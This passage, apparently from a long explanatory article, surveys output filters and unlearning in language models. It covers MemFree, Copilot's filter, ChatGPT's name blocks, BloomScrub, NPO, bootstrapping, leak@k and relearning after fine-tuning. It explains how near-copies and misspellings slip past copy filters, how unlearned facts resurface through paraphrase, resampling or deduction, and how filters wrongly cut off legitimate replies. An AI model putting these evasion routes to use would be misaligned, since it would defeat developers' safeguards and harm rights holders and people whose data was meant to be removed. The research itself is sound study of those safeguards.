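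The human rates may be too high. When Boggia checked an early version of the Italian detector against hand-labelled text, 82% of its matches in model-written text were correct, but only 17% of those in human text were. Most of the false matches were ordinary uses of "but". If the published human rates contain a similar share of errors, the true rates are much lower than 12 and 14.

Boggia also trained Qwen2.5 7B to avoid the figure, using pairs of sentences. One pair replaces a consultant's boast of being an architect of change with the plain statement that they work "as a consultant, with a focus on organisational change". After being trained to prefer the plain version to the emphatic one, the model used the figure slightly more often. Training it directly on about 800 plain versions cut the rate from 75.4 to 1.7.

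This second method stored the change in a small set of extra weights, whose strength Boggia could adjust. At three-quarters strength, the model used the figure 12.3 times per ten thousand words in argumentative texts, almost exactly the human rate. At a quarter strength, however, it used the figure more often in promotional texts than before the change, 96.0 times per ten thousand words compared with 68.5.

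These results show that a short instruction or a modest amount of training can greatly reduce a habit. But Boggia counted only a few forms of the figure and no substitutes, so we can't tell whether the models stopped inflating their claims. A model could follow the instruction by calling the course "a true journey of transformation", which drops the contrast but keeps the inflated claim. It could even keep the contrast by writing "a journey rather than a course", which the detector would miss.

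## Filters that block word-for-word copying

A model can repeat one particular text from its training data, as well as writing habits like "not X but Y" that come from many texts. It has memorised a passage from that data if it gives the passage an unusually high probability. Someone who types the opening words may then get the rest.

Memorised passages can contain private details such as phone numbers, and repeating them can infringe copyright. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes two American rulings that training can be fair use, both in cases where the plaintiffs had no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their work. A German court, whose decision was then under appeal, held that copied output and the memorised text inside a model can both infringe copyright. Developers therefore have good reason to block copied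 output. GitHub's Copilot, which suggests code as programmers type, has an optional filter that withholds suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code.

### The Bloom-filter experiment

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, tested whether blocking exact copies is enough. GitHub hadn't published Copilot's training data or the details of its filter, so they built a stricter one called MemFree. It works as follows:

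1. Before running the model, list every sequence of ten tokens that occurs at least ten times in its training data.
2. Store the list in a Bloom filter, a compact index that starts as a long row of zeros. Seven functions convert each sequence into seven positions in the row, and the software changes those positions to ones.
3. Each time the model proposes a token, look up the sequence formed by that token and the nine before it. If any of its seven positions is still zero, the sequence isn't in the index and the token stands.
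4. If all seven are ones, set the token's probability to zero and try the next most likely token.

This index never misses a sequence on the list, but it gives a false alarm about 1% of the time, when other sequences happen to have filled all seven positions. Allowing these false alarms keeps the index to 1.6 gigabytes for about 800 gigabytes of text.

The researchers tested MemFree on GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters and public training data. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and compared the next 50 tokens it generated with the original. The largest model copied more than 12,000 passages exactly without the filter and four with it. Each of those four occurred fewer than ten times in the training data and so wasn't in the index.

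The researchers measured near-copying with BLEU, a score based on how many of the output's sequences of one to four words also appear in the original. Identical texts score 1, and the researchers counted anything above 0.75 as a near-copy, a cut-off they chose by reading examples. The filter reduced exact copying by a factor of about 3,000, but the average BLEU score stayed around 0.6 for models of every size, which means the average output still shared much of its wording with the original.

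An average doesn't show how many outputs were near-copies. Roughly calculated, a 50-token copy needs only five changes to pass the filter, because replacing every tenth token breaks every ten-token match. If each token is a word, the altered copy still scores about 0.76, just above the cut-off. Most outputs needed fewer than five changes to pass.

Many of the changes were trivial. In a passage about lead ammunition, GPT-Neo had reached "The California Department of Fish and". The filter blocked "Wildlife" and then "Game", so the model wrote the misspelling "Wildife" and continued. The researchers call this "cheating", but it can happen without any intention. When the filter removes one token, a variant is often the next most likely, and the rest of the memorised passage remains a likely continuation.

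The department's name is common enough that this example doesn't show memory of a particular document. With the filter on, the model reproduced a list of ten random-looking constants from a computer program, such as 0x42212163U, adding an L to the end of one, which is stronger evidence of memorisation. Another high-scoring output counted upwards from 293, which requires no memory of the original. Most of the outputs the paper shows with scores above 0.9 are repetitive text or lists of numbers, so a high score alone can exaggerate how much a model has memorised.

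Copilot also produced near-copies with its own filter on. While repeating a well-known software licence, it wrote "redistribut" and put "AS" and "OR" in capitals. When the code before the cursor used French variable names, it wrote most of a famous function from the video game Quake, with its variable names in French. Copilot's filter withholds whole suggestions, so it may not have caused the spelling mistakes. If Copilot drafts several suggestions, the filter could be letting through the ones that already contain mistakes.

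### What MemFree wrongly blocks

MemFree blocks some ordinary ten-token phrases, such as "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog", and even the single word "supercalifragilisticexpialidocious". To estimate the harm, Ippolito and colleagues checked the reference answers from standard language model tests against the index. In a set of summaries of American bills, 89% contained at least one blocked sequence.

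That figure overstates the problem, because only 3% of the sequences in those summaries matched, and about 1% of sequences would match through false alarms alone. A 200-token text with no indexed phrases would still have an 85% chance of at least one false alarm, but this usually changes no more than a word. The real matches matter more because they include names such as "Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974", which a summary can't reword.

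The filter did much worse on Russian, where 43% of the sequences in one test matched. GPT-Neo's vocabulary suits English and breaks Russian words into many tokens, so ten tokens may cover only a few words. Longer sequences would cause fewer wrongful blocks but let more copying through. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), which compares MemFree with newer methods, tests sequence lengths from three to ten tokens.

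### Filters that end the reply

MemFree makes the model continue after each block, which gives it a chance to return to the memorised text. Other filters end the reply instead. In late 2024, ChatGPT users found that the name "David Mayer" stopped the chat with an error message. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports the same error for two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. Asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left also ended the chat. The request contained the name only in reverse, so the filter was probably checking the reply.

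The filter seems to have matched an exact string. Many users suspected that the block concerned David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family. According to ZME Science, ChatGPT would discuss "David de Rothschild" but crashed when it began to write "David Mayer". Because the filter ends the reply, the model can't try a misspelling after the block, but a reply that identifies the person in another way still gets through.

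OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, as Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?* reports. The company fixed this within days, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* lists five other names that still made ChatGPT end its reply. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had taken legal action over a false claim by ChatGPT. OpenAI did not explain the individual blocks. If the block on Hood's name was meant to prevent false claims about him, it also prevented true ones and any mention of other people called Brian Hood.

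Google's Gemini models can stop in a similar way when they copy text. Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, lists "unauthorized citations" among the reasons a reply may end. In *finishReason*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer called Daniel reports that this filter repeatedly cut off a legal assistant as it analysed users' own contracts, leases and police reports. In one case, the reply to a prompt of about 255,000 tokens stopped after 347 tokens. A single complaint doesn't show how common the problem is, but contracts share standard clauses with thousands of others, so quoting a contract accurately could easily trigger a copying filter.

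### Rewriting the copied parts

Software can also let the model finish its reply and then rewrite the copied parts. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called BloomScrub that does this. A Bloom filter finds stretches of at least 25 characters that match a collection of protected texts. If any stretch is longer than a chosen limit, a second model uses the list of copied stretches to rewrite the reply, and the system checks it again. If long quotes remain after several rounds, the system can refuse to answer.

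To test it, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on news articles and then gave the model the first 200 tokens of each article. The table shows the length, in characters, of the longest passage that any reply shared with the real continuation.

| Method | New York Times articles | CNN and Daily Mail articles |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 542 | 314 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 542 | 575 |
| MemFree | 73 | 164 |
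| BloomScrub | 54 | 50 |
| BloomScrub with refusals | 41 | 42 |

The instruction didn't help in the worst case. MemFree greatly shortened the longest copied stretch, but many short stretches can add up to a near-copy. The researchers also counted the edits needed to turn each output into the original article. MemFree's outputs needed only slightly more edits than unprotected ones, while BloomScrub's needed many more, probably because its second model can reword the whole reply.

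Without refusals, 10.9% of BloomScrub's replies in the New York Times test and 5.6% in the other test still contained a copied stretch of more than 50 characters. Some of these were names that nobody could sensibly rewrite, such as "the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints". Refusing removes these names too, but the user then loses the whole reply.

BloomScrub is designed to produce substitutes that keep the facts and change the wording. This is the desired result for a news article, since American copyright law generally doesn't protect facts. But Zhang, Yu and colleagues say that close paraphrase and imitation of style remain an open problem.

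*SCOPE* (Zhang, Hu and Wan, 2025) tries to deal with paraphrases by using a sparse autoencoder to limit the features linked to copyrighted text. It reports less infringement on standard tests and no loss of general ability. But these features represent meaning as well as wording, so limiting them could also interfere with legitimate discussion of a protected book, and a test of general ability might not detect this interference.

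### Near-copies from later models

Larger models released since 2022 also produce near-copies. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues in 2025, when asked directly to continue the first Harry Potter book, Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of it almost word for word, and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, after finding that leading models reproduced the official solutions exactly or almost exactly.

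*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an exact comparison misses. It counted a passage as extractable if the model had at least a one in a thousand chance of producing it from the preceding text. For the open model OLMo 2 32B, 1.42% of Wikipedia passages were extractable when only exact copies counted, and 2.57% when near-copies counted too. In some cases, a model had no chance of producing an exact copy but a more than 85% chance of producing a near-copy, which a filter for exact copies would not block.

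One of their examples makes it possible to estimate what such a filter achieves. Given the preceding text from *The Great Gatsby*, the older model Llama 1 13B wrote the next passage exactly with probability 0.143. Two near-copies had probabilities of 0.148 and 0.067, which brings the total for the three versions to 0.358. Suppose a filter discards every exact copy and has the model try again. By the formula for a ban, the probability of getting one of the two near-copies is then

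(0.358 − 0.143) / (1 − 0.143) ≈ 0.25

The filter blocks every exact copy, yet the chance of getting one of these recognisable versions falls only from 36% to 25%.

### Why a near-copy is evidence of memory

A model needs only a general knowledge of English to write "important" when it can't write "crucial", but one that writes 45 of the 50 words of a news report in the right order has probably memorised the report. A filter like MemFree doesn't change the model's weights, so there is little doubt that text memorised in training is still there. Near-copies are more informative when developers have tried to remove a passage by further training, because a near-copy can show that the attempt failed even if the model never produces the exact passage.

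A word-for-word match is evidence of memorization only if it is long enough to rule out coincidence. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) compared Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B's training data with similar passages the model had never seen. The model reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.5% of the training passages and 1.8% of the unseen ones. About a quarter of the ten-token matches on training passages could therefore be text that any good model would predict.

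A 50-token copy is much stronger evidence of memorization. When the team tested Llama 3.1 70B on books, comparable unseen text was so improbable that a passage with a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, depending on the book, was enough to indicate memorization. A model would almost never produce a passage that unlikely, so the probability of a 50-token copy that appears in ordinary use is far above the threshold.

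This reasoning fails if the passage is already in the prompt. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found that a model told to repeat a text does so equally well whether or not the text was in its training data. A model can likewise quote the contracts in Daniel's prompts without having memorised them.

Adding up many short matches can also overstate how much a model has memorised. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) criticises a study that counted matches as short as five words. In 24 of its 243 results, the study reported that a model had memorised 20 to 51% of a book, although no single output matched more than 20 consecutive words of the excerpt it was meant to reproduce.

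Strict matching can miss copied text. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) found that trivial differences lowered scores based on character edits, which put memorisation close to zero even though any reasonable reader would recognise some outputs as copies.

The more heavily a text is reworded, the harder it is to prove its source. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) points out that a developer accused of using a protected text could have paraphrased it before training. To detect this reliably, a test would have to score the text and its paraphrase nearly the same, whereas the evidence from a near-copy comes largely from the exact words that remain.

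## Unlearned facts that return in other words

Unlike a copying filter, unlearning changes a model's weights. It is meant to remove a fact however the model might word it. But most methods train on one answer that states the fact, and a model can become very unlikely to write that answer while still retaining the fact.

### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation

Ordinary training raises p(y | x), the probability that the model gives answer y to question x. Gradient ascent lowers it for every question and answer in the forget set by minimising

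L_GA = average of log p(y | x)

The logarithm of the answer's probability has no lower limit, so gradient ascent keeps pushing it down however unlikely the answer becomes. This can make the model's output incoherent. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), one model trained this way answered a question about an author's parents by repeating the word "always". A larger model did the same when asked which city the ancient Acropolis is in, a question unrelated to the forget set.

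Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adds a brake. It compares p with p₀, the probability the model gave the same answer before unlearning, and minimises

L_NPO = (2/β) × average of log(1 + r^β), where r = p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)

Differentiating this shows that NPO takes the same steps as gradient ascent, multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). The multiplier starts at 1, when r = 1, and shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes unlikely. The constant β, often 0.1, sets how quickly it shrinks. Developers usually combine either method with ordinary training on material the model should keep.

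How much NPO changes the model depends only on how likely the model is to write the exact answer in the forget set. Once that answer has become very unlikely, NPO almost stops changing the model, even if the model can still state the fact in other words.

### What a model still knew about an invented author

Researchers often test unlearning with TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, which contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 authors invented by GPT-4. They first fine-tune a model on all of them, then use an unlearning method to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Since the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them anywhere else. Researchers can also fine-tune a second model without the removed authors to see how a model answers questions about them when it has to guess.

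Li and colleagues used NPO to remove facts about 10% of the authors from Llama 3.2 1B. When asked which language Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in, the original model replied that she "typically writes her books in English to reach a broad, global audience". After unlearning, it replied, "She mainly writes in English".

The new answer still contains the fact, although the unlearning appears successful on TOFU's usual scores. ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, fell from 1.00 to 0.20, because only three of the original fifteen words ("writes", "in" and "English") appear in the new answer in the same order. The probability score, an average per token, fell from 0.98 to 0.06. If the original answer has 20 tokens, the chance of the exact sentence is now 0.06²⁰, or less than one in 10²⁴. With β = 0.1, NPO's multiplier for this answer would be below 1% of its starting value, so more training would barely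 lower the sentence's probability further.

A third score, the truth ratio, did show some sign that the unlearning was incomplete. It compares how likely the model is to give a reworded right answer with how likely it is to give several wrong ones. After unlearning, the wrong answers were still, on average, only about two-thirds as likely as the right one. But for another author, Rajeev Majumdar, the same score indicated complete success, although the model still set his novels in India.

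"English" and "India" are easy guesses, so these two answers are weak evidence that the model retained anything. The unlearned model gave stronger evidence when asked for another book by Xin Lee Williams with the theme of *The Town That Drowned*. It correctly named *The Village That Vanished*, a title that a model would be very unlikely to produce without having seen it.

### The squeezing effect

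*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) describes the squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of one answer during preference training can concentrate probability on the most likely alternative. Li and colleagues use this effect to explain why unlearned facts return in other words, since many of the answers that were already likely are paraphrases of the target.

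A simplified calculation shows why this differs from a ban. Suppose training could change each token's score directly. A gradient ascent step of size η against token y would lower its score by η(1 − p(y)) and raise the score of every other token v by η·p(v). The most likely alternatives would therefore gain the most, whereas a ban preserves the ratios between their probabilities. The table shows the effect of one step with η = 4 on the earlier example, "Trust is ___ to any negotiation", treating "all other words" as many words with tiny probabilities.

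| Next word | Before | After a ban on "crucial" | After one gradient ascent step |
|---|---|---|---|
| crucial | 0.40 | 0 | 0.03 |
| important | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| key | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| central | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| all other words | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

The ban lowered the probability of saying that trust matters from 0.90 to 0.83. The gradient ascent step raises it to 0.92, even though it almost eliminates "crucial". The calculation shows that suppressing a word can make its meaning more likely, although the outcome is less clear-cut in real training, which changes weights that affect many answers at once.

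To look for the effect in a real model, Li and colleagues generated many answers to each TOFU question from the original model and sorted them by probability into the top 20%, the next 40% and the bottom 40%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, rated the most likely group closest in meaning to the original answers. They then tracked the probabilities of all three groups during unlearning. Under both gradient ascent and NPO, the most likely group at first became more probable as the target became less probable. The effect lasted under NPO but faded under gradient ascent, which later broke the model.

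They also compared the answers after NPO with those of a model retrained without the forgotten authors. The NPO model's answers were considerably closer to the original answers, almost as close as the most likely paraphrases. This is the best evidence that the rewording reflects memory, because the retrained model could guess "English" just as easily.

When training makes one answer less likely, the probability can move to an answer with the opposite meaning instead of a paraphrase. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin et al., 2025) describes likelihood displacement, in which training a model to prefer one answer to another makes the preferred answer less likely too. In one example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" much more likely. The model represents "No" and "Never" in similar ways, so lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of the other. A model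 trained to unlearn a fact could likewise start denying it.

### Pushing down the likely alternatives too

If probability moves to the model's other high-probability answers, an obvious remedy is to suppress those too. Li and colleagues propose two ways to do this, which they call bootstrapping.

The first, BS-T, works on tokens. At each position it takes the model's k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one, which gives a distribution q. It then minimises Σ t(v) log p(v), where

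t = (1 − λ) × (the target token) + λ × q

With λ = 0 this is plain gradient ascent. A larger λ moves more of the downward push to the alternatives.

The second, BS-S, works on whole answers. It has the model write several confident answers to each question in the forget set and treats them as extra material to forget:

L = (1 − λ) × L(original answers) + λ × L(the model's own answers)

Here L can be any unlearning loss, and Li and colleagues got the best results with the one from BS-T.

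In the simplified calculation, BS-T is weaker than it sounds. If the k tokens have total probability S, the score of an alternative among them changes by η·p(v)·(1 − λ/S). With S = 0.9 and λ = 0.2, the researchers' preferred setting for the largest model, the alternatives would still gain 78% as much as under gradient ascent. Only a λ larger than S would push them down. Yet Li and colleagues report that the likely alternatives fell steadily during training with both methods. The cause must be something the calculation leaves out, such as the weights that different answers share.

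The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B on TOFU, with higher scores being better. The forgetting score combines four measures, some of which use reworded answers. The ability score covers other questions and the fluency of the output.

| Model | Forgetting, 10% of authors | Ability | Forgetting, 1% of authors | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
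| NPO | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| BS-T | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| BS-S | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Retrained without the authors | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

With 10% of the authors removed, NPO matches the retrained model's forgetting score. Li and colleagues found that the model still rephrased its answers after NPO on this same forget set, so the score clearly misses much of the problem they set out to solve. We can therefore learn little from a gain of 0.01 about whether BS-S solved it.

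The judge model's ratings are also inconclusive. Li and colleagues count higher similarity ratings for BS-T and BS-S as a success, but the judge's instructions define a rating of 5 as both success and identical meaning, so a high rating might mean that the fact survived.

When asked about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's language, the BS-T model replied fluently but wrongly that her works are mostly in "the Taiwanese dialect". The BS-S model also avoided "English", but its reply broke down into phrases such as "win linguistic language". When asked whether Aysha Al-Hashim's books are available in languages other than English, both models still correctly replied that they are available in many languages, but no longer named French, Spanish and Arabic.

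How much BS-S harms other abilities depends heavily on the material being unlearned. On a test of dangerous biological knowledge, BS-S cut another model's accuracy from 64% to 26%, about the level of guessing. The model's general knowledge score fell from 58% to 54%, compared with 44% after NPO. On a benchmark built from the Harry Potter books, the score for knowledge the model was supposed to keep fell from 0.69 to 0.39. The score on the forgotten books fell to zero, while a model retrained without them scored 0.30, so by the retraining standard BS-S removed too much.

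### Asking the same question many times

Li and colleagues' examples used greedy decoding. Most chatbots sample their answers instead, so a less likely answer can still appear, especially if a user asks again. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure this risk by sampling k answers and taking the expected score of the one that reveals most. If each answer either states the fact or doesn't, leak@k is the probability that at least one of the k answers states it. To estimate it, the researchers sample n answers, count the c that leak, and compute

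leak@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the chance that k answers chosen at random from the n include no leak.

The table shows results for Llama 3.2 1B on TOFU, based on 200 answers per question, sampled at temperature 1 from the full vocabulary. An entailment model classified each answer by whether it implied the correct one. BLUR-NPO is a later variant of NPO, and RULE is the team's own method.

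| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 37.3% | 55.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Retrained without the authors | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |

Most of NPO's rise from 20.6% to 74.5% comes from guessing. The retrained model never saw these authors, yet its figure rises from 16.9% to 62.2%. NPO leaves 31% of the gap between the retrained model and the original with a single answer, and 47% with 128 answers. Repeated sampling therefore reveals knowledge that a single answer misses, but much less than the raw figures suggest.

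In one of Reisizadeh and colleagues' examples, the models were asked which bus route will replace route 666 to Hel in Poland, a fact from a news article. The NPO model gave the correct answer, 669, at least once in 64 samples, but so did the retrained model, so the answer is weak evidence that the NPO model retained the fact. A question about the name of an author born in Tel Aviv in 1930 provides better evidence. With top-p at 1, the NPO model gave the correct name, Moshe Ben-David, at least once in 128 attempts, while even the retrained model's most revealing answer gave the wrong name, Amos Golan.

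A model can output such a name in full because, once it has sampled the first revealing token, it often again assigns high probability to the rest. Leakage depends strongly on the decoding settings. With top-p at 0.2, which removes most unlikely tokens, leakage on TOFU hardly grew with more sampled answers, even at temperature 1.

RULE resembles BS-S but is more selective. In each round, the current model writes many answers to the forget-set questions, and only those that reveal the correct answer join the forget set. BS-S has no such check, so it also suppresses confident wrong answers. RULE's 4.1% is far below the retrained model's 62.2%, so the RULE model answers correctly much less often than it would by guessing. That may suit someone who wants to keep a fact secret, but anyone who noticed the model avoiding one plausible answer could treat that as a clue. BLUR-NPO also scores below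 the retrained model, though by much less.

### Asking in another form

A model can also still give an unlearned fact when the question takes a different form. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) calls this form-dependent bias and tests it on facts about 200 famous people, using direct questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences and multiple-choice questions. It distinguishes forgetting that doesn't transfer to another kind of task from forgetting that doesn't transfer to tokens absent from the training examples.

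In *Do LLMs Really Forget? Evaluating Unlearning with Knowledge Correlation and Confidence Awareness*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) found that the format of the training examples can greatly affect how much a model forgets. They tested all their models with questions answered "Yes", "No" or "Unknown". When they applied NPO to a small set of extra weights in Llama 3 8B, a judge's rating of how well the model knew the facts fell by 18% if the training examples were plain sentences and by 69% if they were questions like those in the test. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rating fell by 39% with plain sentences and 6% with questions. Matching the test format therefore doesn't guarantee better forgetting, and a developer who tests only one format may badly misjudge the result.

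*Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark with several kinds of changed question and concludes that all 13 unlearning methods tested generalised poorly. Suppose a model has unlearned that Prince Charles's son is Prince William. One test refers to Charles by another name, Charles Philip Arthur George. A second reverses the question and asks who Prince William's father is. A third asks for the birthday of Prince Charles's son, which the model can answer only if it still knows who the son is.

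Writing out and unlearning every rewording of a fact would take a great deal of work. Wang, Jing and colleagues instead add random noise to the model's internal representation of the subject's name. They use the resulting change in the probabilities of the model's answers to find which answers depend on knowing the subject, then train the model to make those answers less likely.

### Deducing a removed fact

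A model can reveal an unlearned fact in a single answer that paraphrases it. Someone can also deduce the fact by combining other facts the model retains, even if no answer states it. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) treats paraphrase and deduction as related. Its benchmark uses six types of logical rule, one of which covers paraphrases, aliases and equivalent descriptions of the same person or thing.

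A developer has to suppress more wordings of a fact to stop the model from paraphrasing it, but has to remove other facts, which may be harmless and useful, to stop the model from deducing it. A model may even meet the retraining standard for unlearning and still deduce the fact, if those other facts came from documents nobody asked it to forget.

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, use an invented family as an example. A model has unlearned that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child, but it still knows that Xavier Ross is both Camila's husband and Wyatt's father. The removed fact follows by the rule

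husband(X, Z) and father(Y, Z) → child(X, Y)

which says that if X's husband is Y's father, then Y is X's child. The rule would fail for stepchildren, but the dataset treats it as always valid.

Wu and colleagues call a fact deeply unlearned if nobody can deduce it from what the model still knows. Their dataset has 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, connected by 48 rules. For each target fact, they look for sets of facts whose removal would block every deduction of the target, with no unnecessary facts in the set. Some of these sets contain more than ten facts. Recall is the largest share of any such set that an unlearning method removes, and accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model still knows.

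They tested four methods on four models, removing a single fact at a time. No method reached 80% on both recall and the share of other facts left intact. In the best case, gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B, reaching at least 80% recall left only 77% of the other facts intact. Even 80% recall might not be enough, because every fact in a minimal set is necessary. If the method misses one, the target can still be deduced unless the method has happened to remove something else that blocks the deduction.

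Wei and colleagues studied facts from a real encyclopaedic database. They gave the judge model both the unlearned model's confidence in each target fact and the related facts that the unlearned model retained. In most cases this lowered the measured effectiveness of unlearning by at least 20%. Some of these percentage drops are large only because unlearning had so little effect to begin with. For example, the score for gradient ascent on Llama fell from 0.157 to 0.076, where 1 is complete success.

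Some of the inferences are also weaker than deductions. In one case, a model was no longer confident that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. It still connected the firm with Brookfield Office Properties, which owns the building, and the judge inferred from this that the firm created it. The inference is reasonable but uncertain, because a company can own buildings by many architects.

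In these tests, the reasoning happens outside the unlearned model. Wu and colleagues apply fixed rules, and Wei and colleagues use a judge. The results show that the model still has the facts needed to infer the unlearned one, but don't show how often it would make that inference itself.

In the most recent work, *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) look for the fewest supporting facts a developer needs to remove. In their example, someone can deduce that Ron and Ginny Weasley from *Harry Potter* are siblings either because Arthur is the father of both or because Molly is the mother of both. Each path relies on two facts, and removing one from each path blocks both, so the developer doesn't need to remove all four. Their method searches for such paths, then finds a minimum cut, which is the combination of facts that breaks every path and has the lowest total model confidence.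 The method therefore tends to keep facts in which the model has high confidence.

Researchers tried to remove 100 Harry Potter facts from each of two large models. The table shows the results for negative preference optimization (NPO) combined with training on facts to keep. "Support lost" is 0 if the model is as confident as before in every supporting path, and 1 if all the paths are broken. "Nearby answers kept" is the share of answers about neighbouring facts that stayed the same.

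| Facts removed | Qwen3.5 27B: support lost | Nearby answers kept | Gemma 4 31B: support lost | Nearby answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.56 | 95% | 0.39 | 93% |
| Target and all supporting facts found | 0.95 | 61% | 1.00 | 20% |
| Target and minimum cut | 0.88 | 89% | 0.58 | 84% |

Removing only the target fact also weakened many of the supporting facts. Removing all the supporting facts did far more harm. Doing so with plain gradient ascent reduced Gemma's scores for both nearby answers and general reasoning to zero.

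The minimum cut is clearly a better compromise, but a score of 0.88 is an average over paths, so it doesn't mean that 88% of the targets are safe. One unbroken path is enough to deduce a fact. The search also found no valid path for 4% of Qwen's targets and 7% of Gemma's, although all of them had at least one in the researchers' reference data. The method did worse when there were more facts to remove. On Qwen, the average support lost across five unlearning methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200.

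## Unlearned facts that return after further training

An unlearned model's weights may still contain a fact that no question brings out, and further training can reveal it. In a relapse, the original answer returns only after someone trains the model on other data. A substitute needs no further training, because the model could already express the fact in another form when asked in other words. If the new data in a relapse didn't supply the answer and the model couldn't guess or deduce it, the answer must have survived in the weights.

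Benign relearning occurs when a model recovers unlearned facts after further training on harmless data that does not contain them. This can happen by accident, because companies often fine-tune models for their own purposes.

### The first demonstrations

In an early demonstration, *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama 2 model until it had memorised an excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, then used gradient ascent to unlearn it. Next they fine-tuned the model on general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione, which GPT-4 had written without using any text from the excerpt. When they gave the model the first halves of 15 passages, its continuations were much closer to the book than they had been right after unlearning, and some matched it word for word.

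The researchers also tested single names and titles. The table shows one model's answers about a book by an author invented for TOFU, and another model's answers about the Harry Potter character who campaigns for house-elf rights.

| Stage | Book title | Character |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | Le Petit Sultan | Hermione Granger |
| After unlearning | Tensor Law | Emily |
| After further training | Le Petit Sultan | Hermione Granger |

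The researchers took the further training text from the forget set, but first removed everything that mentioned the book and every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". The answers "Tensor Law" and "Emily" are wrong, so a search for paraphrases would have found nothing in either. The book's title is better evidence than the name because nobody could guess it. In both tests, further training recovered the missing words more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, but less often after heavier unlearning.

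A simpler experiment suggests that a relapse is more likely when the unlearned words appeared together more often in training. Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of first names that included "Anthony Mark", unlearned the lists, and then retrained the model on text that stopped at "Anthony". When the pair had appeared seven times, "Mark" came back in every test after 17 training steps. It came back in 23% of tests when the pair had appeared three times, and in none when the pair had appeared once. Restoring one half of a strong association can apparently restore the other half. But training on gibberish also brought "Mark" back in 9% of tests, so an association with the new data can't be the only cause.

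Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used facts that reveal little about one another, such as the years of unrelated events, so that retraining on some would be less likely to teach the model the others. They applied unlearning to all the facts in Llama 3 8B, then retrained the model on 628 of them and tested it on another 157. If unlearning had only trained the model to suppress this kind of fact, retraining on some of the facts should restore the rest.

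The retrained model's accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining was at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining. This held for every method tested, including RMU, as long as unlearning had left the model's other abilities nearly intact. This figure somewhat overstates the recovery, because the questions had four options and guessing alone gives 25%. If the original model scored 70%, for example, 88% of that would be about 62%, which is about four-fifths of the way from guessing to the original score.

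Results were different for invented birthdays, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. Most of these came back after RMU, but recovery was below 35% after two other methods. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining. So if the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, the two methods left little knowledge of them that this test could detect. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned by fine-tuning are stored more superficially than facts learned in a model's original training, and are easier to remove. If so, benchmarks of invented facts, such as TOFU, make unlearning look more durable than it is.

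They also tried the test on a model that certainly still held the facts. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays quickly raised it to 83%.

### Same subject or same sentence form

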